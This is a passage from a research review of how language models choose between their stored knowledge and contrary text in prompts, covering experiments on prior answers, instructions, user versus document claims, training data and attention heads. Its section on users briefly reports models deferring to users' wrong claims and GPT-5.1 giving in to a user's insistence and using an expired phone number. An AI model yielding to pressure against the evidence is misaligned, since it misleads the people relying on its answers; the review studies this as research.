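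### Testing only the cases that fit

In psychology, confirmation bias covers several tendencies. *CogBias* (2026) lists biased interpretation of ambiguous evidence, selective recall, and testing only cases where one expects one's hypothesis to hold. The last is about how people look for evidence, whereas the models in the passage experiments could not choose what they read.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, studied this kind of search with a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. A model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, such as 2, 4 and 6. It guesses the rule, proposes another three numbers and learns whether they fit, for up to 45 rounds. Suppose it guesses "increasing even numbers" when the rule is "increasing numbers". Proposing 8, 10 and 12 won't reveal the mistake because they fit both rules, but proposing 1, 2 and 3 will because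 they fit only the actual rule.

The researchers tested eight models, three of them both with and without written reasoning, making eleven setups. In all eleven, the models proposed more triples that fitted their current guess than triples that broke it. Setups that tried more triples that broke the guess tended to find the rule more often. Success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

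Prompts based on advice for people helped some models. One prompt told the model to pick a property of its last triple and try the opposite. Another told it to track two complementary rules at once. The paper reports that average success rose from 42% to 56%, which matches the results of the six setups with written reasoning. In the five setups without written reasoning, the first prompt raised average success from 19% to 25%, but the second lowered it to 13%.

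A preference for confirming tests isn't always a mistake in this task. If the hidden rule is narrower than the model's guess, a triple that fits the guess can still break the rule and so refute the guess. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this, but they used mostly broad rules, for which such tests are less informative. When Qwen3-32B reasoned in writing, its success rate rose from 33% to 41%, even though it proposed fewer triples that broke its guess relative to those that fit it. A model's score on this task therefore doesn't show whether it would weigh a supporting passage and a contrary one fairly.

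## Prior answers and instructions in the prompt

A stored answer can also enter the prompt without a supporting passage, as when a model has already given that answer in a conversation before someone shows it a contradicting text. The prompt may also tell the model which source to use. Jeripity Venkata's *Three Regimes* study (May 2026) tested both cases with the same kind of question and contrary sentence.

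He argues that earlier researchers disagreed because they had studied three different situations, which he calls regimes. When a model is given only a contrary text, he expects the coherence of that text to matter most. When the stored answer and the contrary text openly conflict, he expects models to accept the text less often for facts they have learned well. When the task names a source, he expects the instruction to outweigh everything else.

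### Answering before reading the contrary sentence

The study uses 450 PopQA questions in three equal groups, whose entities had 27 to 373 monthly page views (obscure), 379 to 2,864 (middle) and 2,893 to 492,490 (famous). For each question, a program picked a wrong answer of the right type and put it in a sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" (Gus Trikonis directed the film).

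Five models first answered every question without a document. They then received the contrary sentence in three formats. In the first, the sentence appeared alone before the question. In the second, a single message quoted the model's answer, introduced by "You said", before giving the sentence. In the third, the model's answer appeared as its own reply earlier in the conversation, and the next message began "New source disagrees". These tests took 8,970 calls to the models, and a later test of instructions brought the total to 9,970. The table shows how often each model gave the contrary answer.

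| Model | Alone: obscure / famous | "You said": obscure / famous | Earlier reply: obscure / famous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% / 98.7% | 98.0% / 91.3% | 95.3% / 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% / 98.7% | 99.3% / 98.7% | 94.6% / 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% / 97.3% | 96.7% / 98.0% | 96.0% / 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% / 94.0% | 83.3% / 78.0% | 64.4% / 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% / 72.0% | 82.0% / 52.7% | 84.6% / 53.8% |

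The three closed models (Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini) accepted the contrary sentence 97.6% to 99.1% of the time overall when it stood alone. When they had already given their answer in an earlier reply, Claude and GPT-5.5 still accepted the sentence on most obscure facts but resisted it on more than a quarter of the famous ones, while Gemini hardly changed. Llama resisted about as much when the prompt quoted its answer as when it had given that answer in an earlier reply.

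DeepSeek's low rates are partly due to evasive answers. In the version with an earlier reply, 25.5% of its answers matched neither side. About 72% of the rest followed the contrary sentence, which is close to Llama's overall rate.

In his discussion of safety, Jeripity Venkata writes that GPT-5.5 follows the contrary sentence 94.6% of the time after an earlier reply, even on famous facts. In his results, the rate is 71.0% for famous facts and 94.6% for obscure ones. He uses the wrong figure to argue that a false sentence would almost certainly override GPT-5.5's knowledge of a famous film. At 71.0%, that is likely but far from certain.

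### The size of the popularity effect

Jeripity Venkata also used logistic regression to estimate how acceptance after an earlier reply changes with page views. For Claude, the coefficient is −0.391 per unit of the logarithm of page views plus one. If the logarithm is natural, going from 100 to 10,000 views changes the log odds of acceptance by

−0.391 × ln(10,001 / 101) = −1.80

The odds are therefore multiplied by e^−1.80, or about 0.17. If Claude accepts the contrary sentence on 95% of facts with 100 views, the odds are 19 to 1. At 10,000 views, the odds would be about 3.2 to 1, or 76% acceptance, which is close to the fall in the table. With base-10 logarithms, acceptance would fall only to about 90%.

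The coefficients for the other models range from −0.376 for GPT-5.5 to −0.503 for Gemini. But a regression that pools all five models has a coefficient of −0.918, nearly twice the size of the largest individual one. The pooled regression probably uses base-10 logarithms. Dividing −0.918 by 2.303, the natural logarithm of 10, gives −0.399, which is in line with the individual models. If −0.918 were a natural-log coefficient, an increase from 100 to 10,000 views would multiply the odds by 0.015, a far stronger effect than any of the five models shows.

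Gemini has the largest coefficient even though it shows almost no difference between obscure and famous facts. It accepted the contrary sentence in 96% of cases, so the estimate depends on fewer than 20 answers. The confidence interval runs from −0.902 to −0.104. When the analysis includes answers that match neither side, the effect is no longer statistically significant for Gemini but remains significant for the other four models.

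The pooled regression also included the number of edits to each entity's Wikidata entry, which did not predict acceptance. *DYNAMICQA* found that edits did predict resistance. The regression doesn't refute this, because PopQA mostly asks about stable facts, such as a film's director, and Jeripity Venkata counted all edits to an entity, not just edits to the fact in the question.

When the contrary sentence stood alone, popularity had little visible effect on the closed models. Jeripity Venkata takes this to support his claim that different predictors matter in different regimes. But if a model accepted the sentence on 99.9% of obscure facts, and popularity multiplied the odds of acceptance by 0.17, the model would still accept it on 99.4% of famous ones, a difference too small to notice. Llama, which did not always accept the sentence, showed a clear effect of popularity with no earlier reply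 in the prompt.

He attributes some of Llama's resistance to the absurdity of certain contrary answers, such as one naming an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. But most of the 60 cases involved facts that Llama had answered correctly without a document. Removing all 60 weakened the popularity effect in the version with an earlier reply, though the effect remained statistically significant.

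### Fame or knowledge?

Models also answer questions about famous facts correctly more often, so popularity may partly stand in for whether the first answer was right. Without a document, accuracy ranged from 39.6% for DeepSeek to 62.0% for GPT-5.5, and a model that guessed its first answer has little basis for keeping it. When the prompt quoted Llama's first answer, Llama switched in 83.0% of cases if that answer was wrong and in 56.6% if it was right. The difference was under 5 points in the other models. Jin and colleagues had reported the opposite for ChatGPT, which kept its wrong answers more often than its right ones. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the regressions don't adjust for whether the first answer was right.

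His follow-up, *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), separates the two a little better. He took 100 of the most viewed and 100 of the least viewed PopQA entities and had eight model setups reason in writing and rate their confidence from 1 to 5 before answering. Among the obscure facts, a model's stated confidence predicted whether it followed the document, but page views did not. Each extra point of confidence lowered the odds of following the document by about 38%. Models were also slightly more confident on obscure facts that they had answered correctly beforehand.

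Mozafari and colleagues found that page views rank obscure entities poorly, so the failure of page views here is unsurprising. The models gave their confidence ratings after reading the contrary document and writing out their reasoning, so a low rating may partly result from the conflict. Only a rating given before the model reads the document could show that low confidence leads it to follow the document.

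### Why an earlier reply increases resistance

Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference between quoting an answer and placing it in an earlier reply to conversation structure alone. However, he also changes the wording, telling the model that a new source disagrees only in the version with an earlier reply. That warning of a conflict might itself make the model resist.

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) provide some support for that possibility in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*. They gave five models documents that contradicted facts the models had repeatedly stated correctly, and asked for an answer with a short justification. Only about a third of the justifications mentioned the conflict. In all five models, responses that mentioned it were much more likely to give the stored answer. This is a correlation, and an implausible document could make a model both more likely to mention the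 conflict and less likely to accept the document's claim. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.6-27B also sometimes mentioned the conflict and still followed the document.

A cleaner test changes almost nothing in the prompt except whether the earlier answer is visible. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city. Gemma then received advice from a second, fictitious model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The prompt either displayed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". When the advice opposed that answer, Gemma changed its answer in 39.2% of cases with the first answer visible and 85.0% with it hidden.

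In another version of the experiment, the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model. Averaged over all types of advice, Gemma departed from the answer about equally often whether it was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%). In the original experiment, the rates were 13.1% and 32.5%, so for Gemma the effect depended on the answer being presented as its own. On a simple task of picking out the even number, Gemma changed its answer in 74.5% of cases when the researchers had swapped in a wrong one, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was shown, which suggests it was not just copying what it saw.

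Because the advice came with a stated accuracy, the ideal response can be calculated exactly. With two options, opposing advice from a source that is right 70% of the time should change the answer only if the model was less than 70% sure. Advice with 50% accuracy is no better than chance and should change nothing. When its initial answer was hidden, Gemma usually switched unless its initial confidence was above 77% for advice with 50% accuracy, 92% for 60% and 96% for 70%. Its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have after opposing advice, but only 1.1 times as far after agreeing advice.

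Gemma gave too much weight to opposing advice, the reverse of a bias towards agreeing evidence, and seeing its own earlier answer counteracted this. Kumaran and colleagues found both tendencies in GPT-4o as well. A visible earlier answer can therefore make a model less likely to change its answer without making it give extra weight to evidence that supports that answer. The advice in these experiments was only a letter and an accuracy figure, so the weights may differ for a written passage.

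In some settings, a prior answer in the prompt may influence a model even when it isn't presented as the model's own. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) reports that models kept a wrong stored answer more often when the researchers added it to the end of the document under the words "Unrelated text". The prompt did not attribute the answer to the model.

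### Telling the model which source to use

To test the effect of instructions, Jeripity Venkata gave the same five models 100 of the questions with the contrary sentence included. In one prompt, he told them to answer only from the document and ignore prior knowledge. In the other, he told them to use their own knowledge, not the document, and warned that the document might contain errors.

| Model | Followed the document when told to | Followed it when told to use own knowledge | Answers matching neither side, own knowledge |
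|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 6.1% | 18 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 7.6% | 34 of 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 11.8% | 49 of 100 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 50.6% | 19 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 70.8% | 11 of 100 |

The last column is not in the paper but follows from its results. The rates for obscure, middling and famous facts imply that Gemini gave the contrary answer to 6 of the 100 questions. The overall rate of 11.8% is therefore 6 out of 51, which excludes the 49 answers that matched neither side. The same calculation reproduces the rates for the other four models.

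The instruction clearly stopped the closed models from repeating the contrary answer, but they did not always give their trained answer instead, probably because they didn't know many of the facts. Jeripity Venkata states that Claude gives its trained answer 92.4% of the time under this instruction, but this is true only when Claude gives a definite answer. Claude gave its trained answer to 61 of the 100 questions overall.

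Popularity still mattered when models were instructed to use their own knowledge. Llama followed the document on 55.9% of obscure facts and 27.3% of famous ones, and DeepSeek on 76.5% and 39.4%. Claude's rate fell from 11.8% to zero, but this was a drop of only four answers. In the follow-up, when models followed the document on a famous fact despite the instruction, they had got the fact wrong without a document in 46% of cases.

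Sun and colleagues found much weaker obedience in GPT-5.2. When it had to answer from its own knowledge, plausible contrary passages cut its accuracy by more than half. Stronger and weaker instructions changed the overall scores but not the ranking of the passages. The two studies used different texts as well as different models. Sun and colleagues used full passages, and took the plausible contrary answers from question sets in which more than one answer is defensible. Jeripity Venkata used single sentences with wrong names chosen at random, and warned the models about errors. GPT-5.5's low rate may therefore not hold for a persuasive paragraph.

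Conflict interfered little when the task was only to copy a sentence from the passage, but it did interfere when GPT-4o had to grade answers against a reference. In one case, the question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the reference answer was yes. The answer being graded also said yes, but it repeated the passage's advice to apply motor oil. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous, which is sensible medical judgement but departs from the instruction to grade against the reference.

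*Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* tests instructions of increasing strength. When a prompt asked models to combine the passage with their own knowledge, few kept their stored answer in more than 10% of cases where the passage contradicted it. Telling them to trust their own knowledge in a conflict nearly doubled that share, and having them first write out what they knew raised it further. Even then, few exceeded 60% on scientific or factual questions. OpenAI's o1 kept its stored answers more often than the others. For GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1-70B, the memorization ratio reached nearly 80% on the most popular questions, almost twice the figure for the least popular.

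Smaller models may not follow even a forceful rule. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a rule that the documentation for an agent's skills "MUST take absolute and total precedence" when it conflicts with the agent's memory. With the rule, GPT-OSS followed the documentation in 97% to 100% of cases for three of the four types of conflict. Llama-3.1-8B followed it in 52% of factual conflicts without the rule and 41% with it. That drop is small enough to be chance, but it is not the improvement the rule was meant to produce.

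An instruction can change a model's answer without much changing the reasoning it writes first. In his follow-up, Jeripity Venkata compared a prompt that included an earlier reply with one that told models to use their own knowledge. In 71 cases, a model accepted the contrary answer under one prompt and rejected it under the other. The written reasoning in these pairs was almost as similar as in pairs with matching answers (0.784 against 0.817 on a scale where 1 means identical). For example, Claude described Tsutomu Seki as an astronomer, a discoverer of comets and a guitar teacher under both prompts, but accepted the claim that he was a politician under only one of them.

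### How well the three regimes hold up

The instruction test supports the part of Jeripity Venkata's framework that concerns tasks. He calls the instruction the most powerful variable in the study, but unlike popularity, it changes which answer is correct.

There is less evidence for the other two regimes. The study never varied coherence, which he names as the predictor when a text stands alone. He also puts mixed passages and earlier replies in the same regime, although none of his prompts contained a supporting passage. Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest that the two may work differently, since a model's own earlier answer had an effect that another model's answer did not.

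The framework is also meant to resolve four contradictions in the literature, but one of them rests on a faulty reference. Jeripity Venkata contrasts a paper he attributes to Augenstein with one by Xie and colleagues, but the identifier he gives for the Augenstein paper is that of the Xie paper. There is no contradiction, because the same paper reports both that models accept a contrary passage presented alone and that they resist more when a supporting passage is also present.

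### Irrelevant text

Jeripity Venkata adds that any text in the prompt, even if irrelevant, suppresses stored knowledge. His example is a model that knows who directed *The Dark Knight* but fails to answer after reading a passage about medieval poetry. Citing *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, he reports that this happens in more than 60% of cases across six models and three kinds of knowledge.

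The cited result is narrower, because the researchers report the figure of more than 60% only for scientific knowledge. On common-sense questions, GPT and Llama models reached accuracies of up to 80% with irrelevant passages in the prompt. These passages were also related in topic to the questions. If the question was about someone's occupation, the passage was about another person's occupation, so a model could easily mistake it for the intended source.

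Much of the apparent suppression also consists of models choosing "unknown", which was one of the options. The table shows how often they chose it on factual questions from PopQA they had answered correctly without a passage.

| Model | Combine both sources | Trust your own knowledge | Write out your knowledge first |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 50.4% | 13.5% | 0.5% |
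| Llama 3.1-70B | 55.1% | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 80.6% | 41.8% | 4.6% |

Changing the wording recovered most of these answers, so the models still had the knowledge. The irrelevant passage seems to have made them treat the question as one to answer from the text, even though the instructions were to use both sources.

Relevant but incomplete text can have the same effect. Some scientific questions required a model to combine a new fact from the passage with one it already knew. Llama 3.1-70B chose "unknown" on 23.9% of these questions without the passage and 62.7% with it. The researchers read 200 of its failures on questions it had answered correctly without the passage. In 93.5% of them, it relied on the passage and the answer options, and wrote that the information was insufficient.

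To explain the mechanism, Jeripity Venkata cites work on components that lose information from the prompt or overwrite it with stored knowledge. These components would make a model ignore a document, which is the opposite of the effect he is explaining. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) describes a process that fits better, in which early attention to the text in the prompt weakens the later layers that recall facts about an entity.

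### Users and documents

A contrary claim can come from the user as well as from a document. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared these two sources in 27 models, using common-sense questions and school mathematics problems. Each prompt attributed a right or wrong answer to the user, to a document or to both. The prompts used shared templates, so they differed mainly in the source they named.

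They estimated how much a correct claim from each source multiplied the odds of a correct answer. For GPT-4o on the common-sense questions, a user's claim multiplied the odds by 7.88 and a document's by 10.53, a ratio of 0.75. The document had more influence (a ratio below 1) in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set. But its advantage was small on average, with a mean ratio of 0.895 and a range from 0.43 to 1.55. Many of the models are closely related, so the 54 combinations are not independent tests.

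This ratio measures only the influence of correct claims, but the results for wrong claims show the same pattern. On average, models kept a correct answer in 41% of cases when a user contradicted it and 31% when a document did. They accepted 87% of corrections from users and 90% from documents. Most models therefore deferred to either source without distinguishing well between correct and wrong claims.

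The preference for documents almost disappeared when GPT-4o tailored the claims to the question instead of filling an answer into a template. The average ratio rose from about 0.85 to between 0.97 and 0.99, and the models also relied less on their own knowledge. The wording of a claim can evidently matter more than its source. When Li and colleagues instructed Qwen3-8B to rely only on itself, the share of correct answers it kept when given wrong claims rose from 45.3% to 56.5%, and it was no less likely to accept correct claims.

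*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) also finds that the named source matters. Across several languages, models objected less to false statements attributed to a textbook than to ones attributed to a friend. But when Luo and colleagues embedded false documents in realistic requests, most models completed the task whether the document looked like a social media post or a scientific article. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often as the documents became more formal and detailed, perhaps because the extra detail gave it more falsehoods to notice.

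Users may have more influence when they dispute the evidence directly. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models gave too much weight to users' claims that external evidence contradicted. *KC-Bench* (2026) describes a case involving a personal assistant agent. A database listed two phone numbers and marked one "Not in Use". Some models correctly concluded that this number had expired, but models including GPT-5.1 gave in and used it when a simulated user kept insisting. The benchmark presents this as one example, not as a rate, but it shows that a model can abandon a correct conclusion even when the evidence for it is still in the prompt.

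## Evidence from training data and from inside the network

Researchers have trained small models on invented facts, controlling how often each fact appeared, to test whether repeated exposure to a fact makes a model resist text that contradicts it. Others have altered parts of trained models to find out which parts produce the stored answer and which copy an answer from the prompt.

### Models trained on invented people

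Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on biographies of 50,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university and field of study. The researchers tested whether the model could recall these details without a passage, and whether it could find the details of new people in a passage. They also gave it altered biographies of people from the training data, to see whether its answers would match the altered passage or the original biography.

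In the first version of the training data, each detail appeared only once per document. The model learned the facts but not how to use a passage, so it always kept its stored answers. In the second version, each document contained two differently worded biographies of each of three people, shuffled together, so the model could predict the second biography by copying from the first. It learned to copy first and to recall the facts later, and when given altered biographies, it consistently followed them. It did so even though it gave the correct detail an average probability of 99.8% without a passage, so high confidence alone did not make it resist contrary information.

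Resistance appeared once the training documents contained errors. Kim and colleagues altered details in the earlier biography with a probability of 1% and left the later one correct. The model at first followed contrary passages, but switched to its stored answers as it learned the facts. The researchers suggest that errors limit the accuracy of copying, here to about 99%, so recall becomes the better method once its accuracy passes that level. The model's average probability for the correct detail was 99.7%, almost the same as before. Two models with nearly equal confidence in the same facts therefore responded to contrary text in opposite ways, depending on how reliable text had been during training.

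The 1% figure may not apply to ordinary text. In these documents the correct detail always followed the error, so training rewarded the model for disregarding the earlier biography. A web page that gets a fact wrong may repeat the mistake, and training on it would then reward the model for copying the mistake.

The errors also made the model worse at using passages about new people. The researchers largely prevented this by making some people appear much more often than others in the training data. In the skewed data, the most common person appeared about 100 times as often as the hundredth most common. The table shows how often the model found the right detail about a new person at the end of training.

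| Details altered in training | All people equally common | Skewed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

Kim and colleagues suggest that people who appear rarely in the training data preserve the skill because the model can't predict their details from memory. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) had already found that, in a task with 12,800 categories, the same degree of skew let a network learn both from its prompt and from repeated training examples.

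With skewed data and 1% errors, the model learned to keep its stored answers about the most common 5% of people, but it still followed contrary passages about the rarest 5%, even on some details it could recall correctly. Because the researchers generated the names and details at random, common people differed systematically from rare ones only in how often they appeared. The result is therefore good evidence that frequent exposure can make a model resist contrary passages.

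However, exposure had this effect only when the training data also contained errors. For people who appeared often in training, the model kept 97.0% of its stored answers when the data contained 1% errors, but only 19.5% when it contained none.

### Exposure in larger models

The developers of Pythia and OLMo publish copies of their models from different stages of training. Kim and colleagues tested these copies on false claims about capitals and found the same sequence, in which the models favoured the prompt early in training and later shifted towards stored answers. Larger Pythia models ended with a stronger preference for stored answers. This evidence is correlational, because many other abilities also change during training.

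*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found a less orderly pattern when the examples in a prompt reversed the usual labels, such as by calling positive reviews negative. During training, models repeatedly switched between following the examples and using the usual labels. On film reviews, small models kept to the usual labels and large ones often followed the prompt, the opposite of how size affected answers about capitals. The tasks differ, however, because the examples here define what the labels mean, while a false sentence about Poland's capital doesn't change the capital.

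In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) counted how often countries and cities appeared in Pythia's 210 million training documents. They paired each country with every other country's capital, which gave 62,992 prompts (Fouilhé and colleagues later repeated the experiment). Models kept the true capital more often when the country was common in the training data, and gave the false capital less often when that city was common. Longpre and colleagues had found the opposite for people's names, where T5 accepted famous substitutes more readily. A likely reason is that a model strongly associates a famous capital such as Beijing with its own country, so calling it the capital of Poland contradicts two well-known facts.

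Later training can override these preferences, so they don't depend only on how often a fact appeared in the original training. After instruction training on a public dataset, the share of stored answers about capitals fell from 86.8% to 18.3% in Pythia-6.9B and from 55.1% to 21.4% in OLMo-7B. But Du and colleagues found that most of their models accepted fewer false claims after such training, so the effect probably depends on the training examples or the form of the question. Kim and colleagues raised or lowered their small model's resistance with just 500 further training steps by changing the share of errors in the documents.

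### Repetition and variety

Counts of mentions also don't measure how much the presentation of a fact varies between texts. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters invented facts, such as that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained some models on the same statement in two fixed formats, and others on 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions and consequences.

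Models trained on the repeated statement could often state the fact but not apply it. For example, they might report Zorvathine's melting behaviour without concluding that a Zorvathine container for liquid nitrogen would melt. The share of answers containing the fact was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. For models trained on varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. Longer training on the repeated statement did not consistently help.

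The difference was even larger when the 4-billion-parameter model learned twenty facts in sequence. It answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly after training on repeated statements, and 46% after training on varied examples. Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on an earlier fact by 37.6 points, while using them for the earlier fact itself made no clear difference.

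Forgetting was also incomplete. In 54 cases where the model failed every question about a fact it had learned from repeated statements, it typically retained 69% of the increase that training had produced in the statement's log probability. The study shows that equal exposure can leave knowledge of very different strength, and that a model can retain traces of a fact it can't state when asked. It doesn't show whether varied exposure increases resistance to contrary passages, because O'Neill and colleagues did not show their models any.

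### How recall and copying compete

A transformer represents each token of a prompt as a list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Each layer has attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's numbers into a score for every possible next token.

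Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced how two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, answer questions about capitals after reading a false claim. They disabled parts of the network, or blocked attention between particular tokens, and measured how the probability of the answer changed. For the claim that London is the capital of Poland, their account has four steps:

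1. Feed-forward blocks in the early layers add associated information to the tokens for Poland and London.
2. Attention heads pass the question's relationship ("capital of") to the last token, followed by its subject (Poland).
3. In later layers, "memory heads" bring Warsaw from the tokens for Poland to the last token, while "context heads" copy London from the false claim.
4. The model adds up these contributions and tends to give the answer with the higher score.

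The difference between two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds between them. Suppose the context heads put London 3 points ahead and the memory heads put Warsaw 2 points ahead. Leaving aside a rescaling step, London leads by 1 point, so its odds are e¹, or about 2.7 to 1. Without the memory heads, they would be e³, or about 20 to 1. The outcome therefore depends on how strongly the model copies from the context as well as how strongly it recalls the fact.

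*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found that attention heads can also favour a stored answer by suppressing the contrary one. Given prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", GPT-2 small gave the contrary answer 96% of the time. The heads that most favoured the stored answer, Apple, attended to the word "Google" and lowered its score rather than raising Apple's. Two of these heads accounted for about 70% of all the heads' contributions against the contrary answer. A model may therefore keep a stored answer because it suppresses copying from the prompt rather than because it recalls the fact strongly.

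In the model trained on error-free biographies, Kim and colleagues switched off the heads it used most for copying. Its share of stored answers about common people rose from 19.5% to 88.0%. The model had stored these facts, but copying usually overrode them. When the researchers doubled the strength of the copying heads in the model trained with 1% errors, it still gave its stored answer 74.8% of the time.

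Tracing attention also helps explain how a model answers when it reads one text that supports its stored answer and one that contradicts it. GPT-2 XL gave the stored answer 97.6% of the time when it read one true and one false sentence about a capital. Jin and colleagues found that it copied this answer from the true sentence and no longer drew it from the tokens for the country. A model that seems to rely on memory may therefore be choosing between two texts. The true sentence came first in their prompt template, so its position may have contributed to the result.

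### Changing attention heads

Researchers can test this account by strengthening, weakening or removing particular heads. To choose which heads to remove, Jin and colleagues ran a model on the normal prompt and on a copy that replaced the false capital with a placeholder. They then inserted one head's output from the second run into the first and measured how the balance between the two answers changed.

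| Study | Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Pythia-1.4B | Output of one memory head multiplied by −0.7 | Contrary answers rose from 26% to 86.2% |
| Yu and colleagues | Pythia-1.4B | Same head strengthened | Stored answers rose from 43% to 50% |
| Ortu and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Attention of two heads to the contrary word multiplied by 5 | Stored answers rose from 4% to 50% |
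| Ortu and colleagues | Pythia-6.9B | Same change to three heads | Stored answers rose from 30% to 50% |
| Jin and colleagues | Average of eight models | Removal of heads that work against the stored answer | Stored answers rose from 49.7% to 93.7% |
| Jin and colleagues | Average of eight models | Removal of heads that work against the contrary answer | Contrary answers rose from 50.3% to 88.8% |

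These are large effects from small changes, but the table's averages include no model larger than 13 billion parameters, and the answers are mostly single words or names. The heads may also be specific to a subject. The memory head in Pythia-1.4B mainly promotes geographical words, and when Yu and colleagues applied the same change to facts about many subjects, both stored and contrary answers became less common. The heads that Jin and colleagues found with capitals also worked for other geographical facts, about official languages, countries and continents. On a broader set of search questions with retrieved passages, removing heads improved the recall of correct answers by an average of only 6.2%.

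Reversing the memory head also eliminated the effect of frequency, so Pythia-1.4B treated common and rare countries alike. Frequent exposure may therefore act partly through this head. But stored answers had fallen to 4%, which left little room for differences between countries. Strengthening a copying head changed the answers less and did not eliminate the effect of frequency.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiments of Ortu and colleagues. Without the false claim, GPT-2 small's top answer was correct for only 5,179 of the original 10,000 prompts, so many prompts had tested facts the model didn't know. After removing such prompts, they confirmed most of the main findings in the two original models. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, changing the most influential attention heads raised the share of stored answers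 only from 15% to 22%.

Rewording the prompt was about as effective as changing the heads. GPT-2 small gave the stored answer 5% of the time when the prompt ended by repeating the start of the false sentence, and 49.8% of the time when it ended with a question. Changing the heads as well raised the memorization ratio to 94%, but about a third of the answers then matched neither the stored answer nor the one in the false sentence, so the model gave the stored answer only 64% of the time.

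The results also varied by subject. More than half of the prompts concerned vehicles or electronics, where a product's name often contains the answer, as in "Nintendo DS Lite". In most other subjects, GPT-2 small still usually gave the contrary answer after the change. Some of what looked like recall may therefore have been copying from the name.

### Neurons and steering directions

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) looked beyond attention heads to entropy neurons, units in the last feed-forward block that affect how widely a model spreads its probability but barely change the ranking of tokens. They fixed 12 of these neurons at their average values in a small model, Phi-1.5. This changed more answers than 99% of random sets of 12 other neurons did.

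The effect was tiny, with only 0.4% of stored answers becoming contrary ones, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. Most of the shift towards copying came from answers that had matched neither side, 2.5% of which became contrary. The shifts that the paper highlights in other models range from 2% in Pythia-1.4B to 6.2% in Llama-3-8B. These neurons may help regulate copying, but they explain little about why Phi-1.5 keeps a stored answer.

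Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, obtained much larger effects by changing the numbers for the last token in a single layer. They averaged these numbers over many questions without a passage, did the same with contrary passages, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a steering direction, v. When the model answers a new question, they adjust its state:

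new state = old state + α × v

A positive α favours stored answers and moves the model towards the state it is usually in when given no passage, while a negative α favours contrary answers. The table shows the results on word-swapped passages.

| Model | Stored answers: before / after | Contrary answers: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% / 56.8% | 49.4% / 55.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% / 54.6% | 36.7% / 56.0% |
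| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8% / 80.9% | 52.6% / 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.2% / 59.0% | 45.8% / 60.2% |

Without steering, Llama kept 42.6% of its stored answers on easy questions and 12.4% on hard ones. Steering raised these figures to 62.4% and 49.8%. The stored answers to many hard questions were evidently available in the network, even though the model normally followed the passage.

The direction v comes from comparing prompts with and without a passage, so it could reflect the presence of any text rather than conflict. Lou and colleagues therefore also derived directions from irrelevant passages. On one dataset, such a direction raised the share of stored answers from 15.9% to 74.0%, while the direction from contrary passages raised it to 86.5%. Across four datasets, directions from irrelevant passages produced 48% to 82% of the gain from contrary passages. Much of v thus seems to reflect whether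 the model answers from text at all, which fits the finding that irrelevant passages can suppress stored answers.

Steering can also introduce errors when nothing in the prompt contradicts the model. On questions that Llama had answered perfectly, steering towards stored knowledge reduced accuracy to between 80.8% and 98.0%, depending on the dataset. Steering in the other direction raised Llama's score from 62% to 82% on a test that requires following documents with deliberately altered facts, but only from 23.7% to 25.8% on a test with ordinary retrieved pages.

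### Longer and more coherent passages

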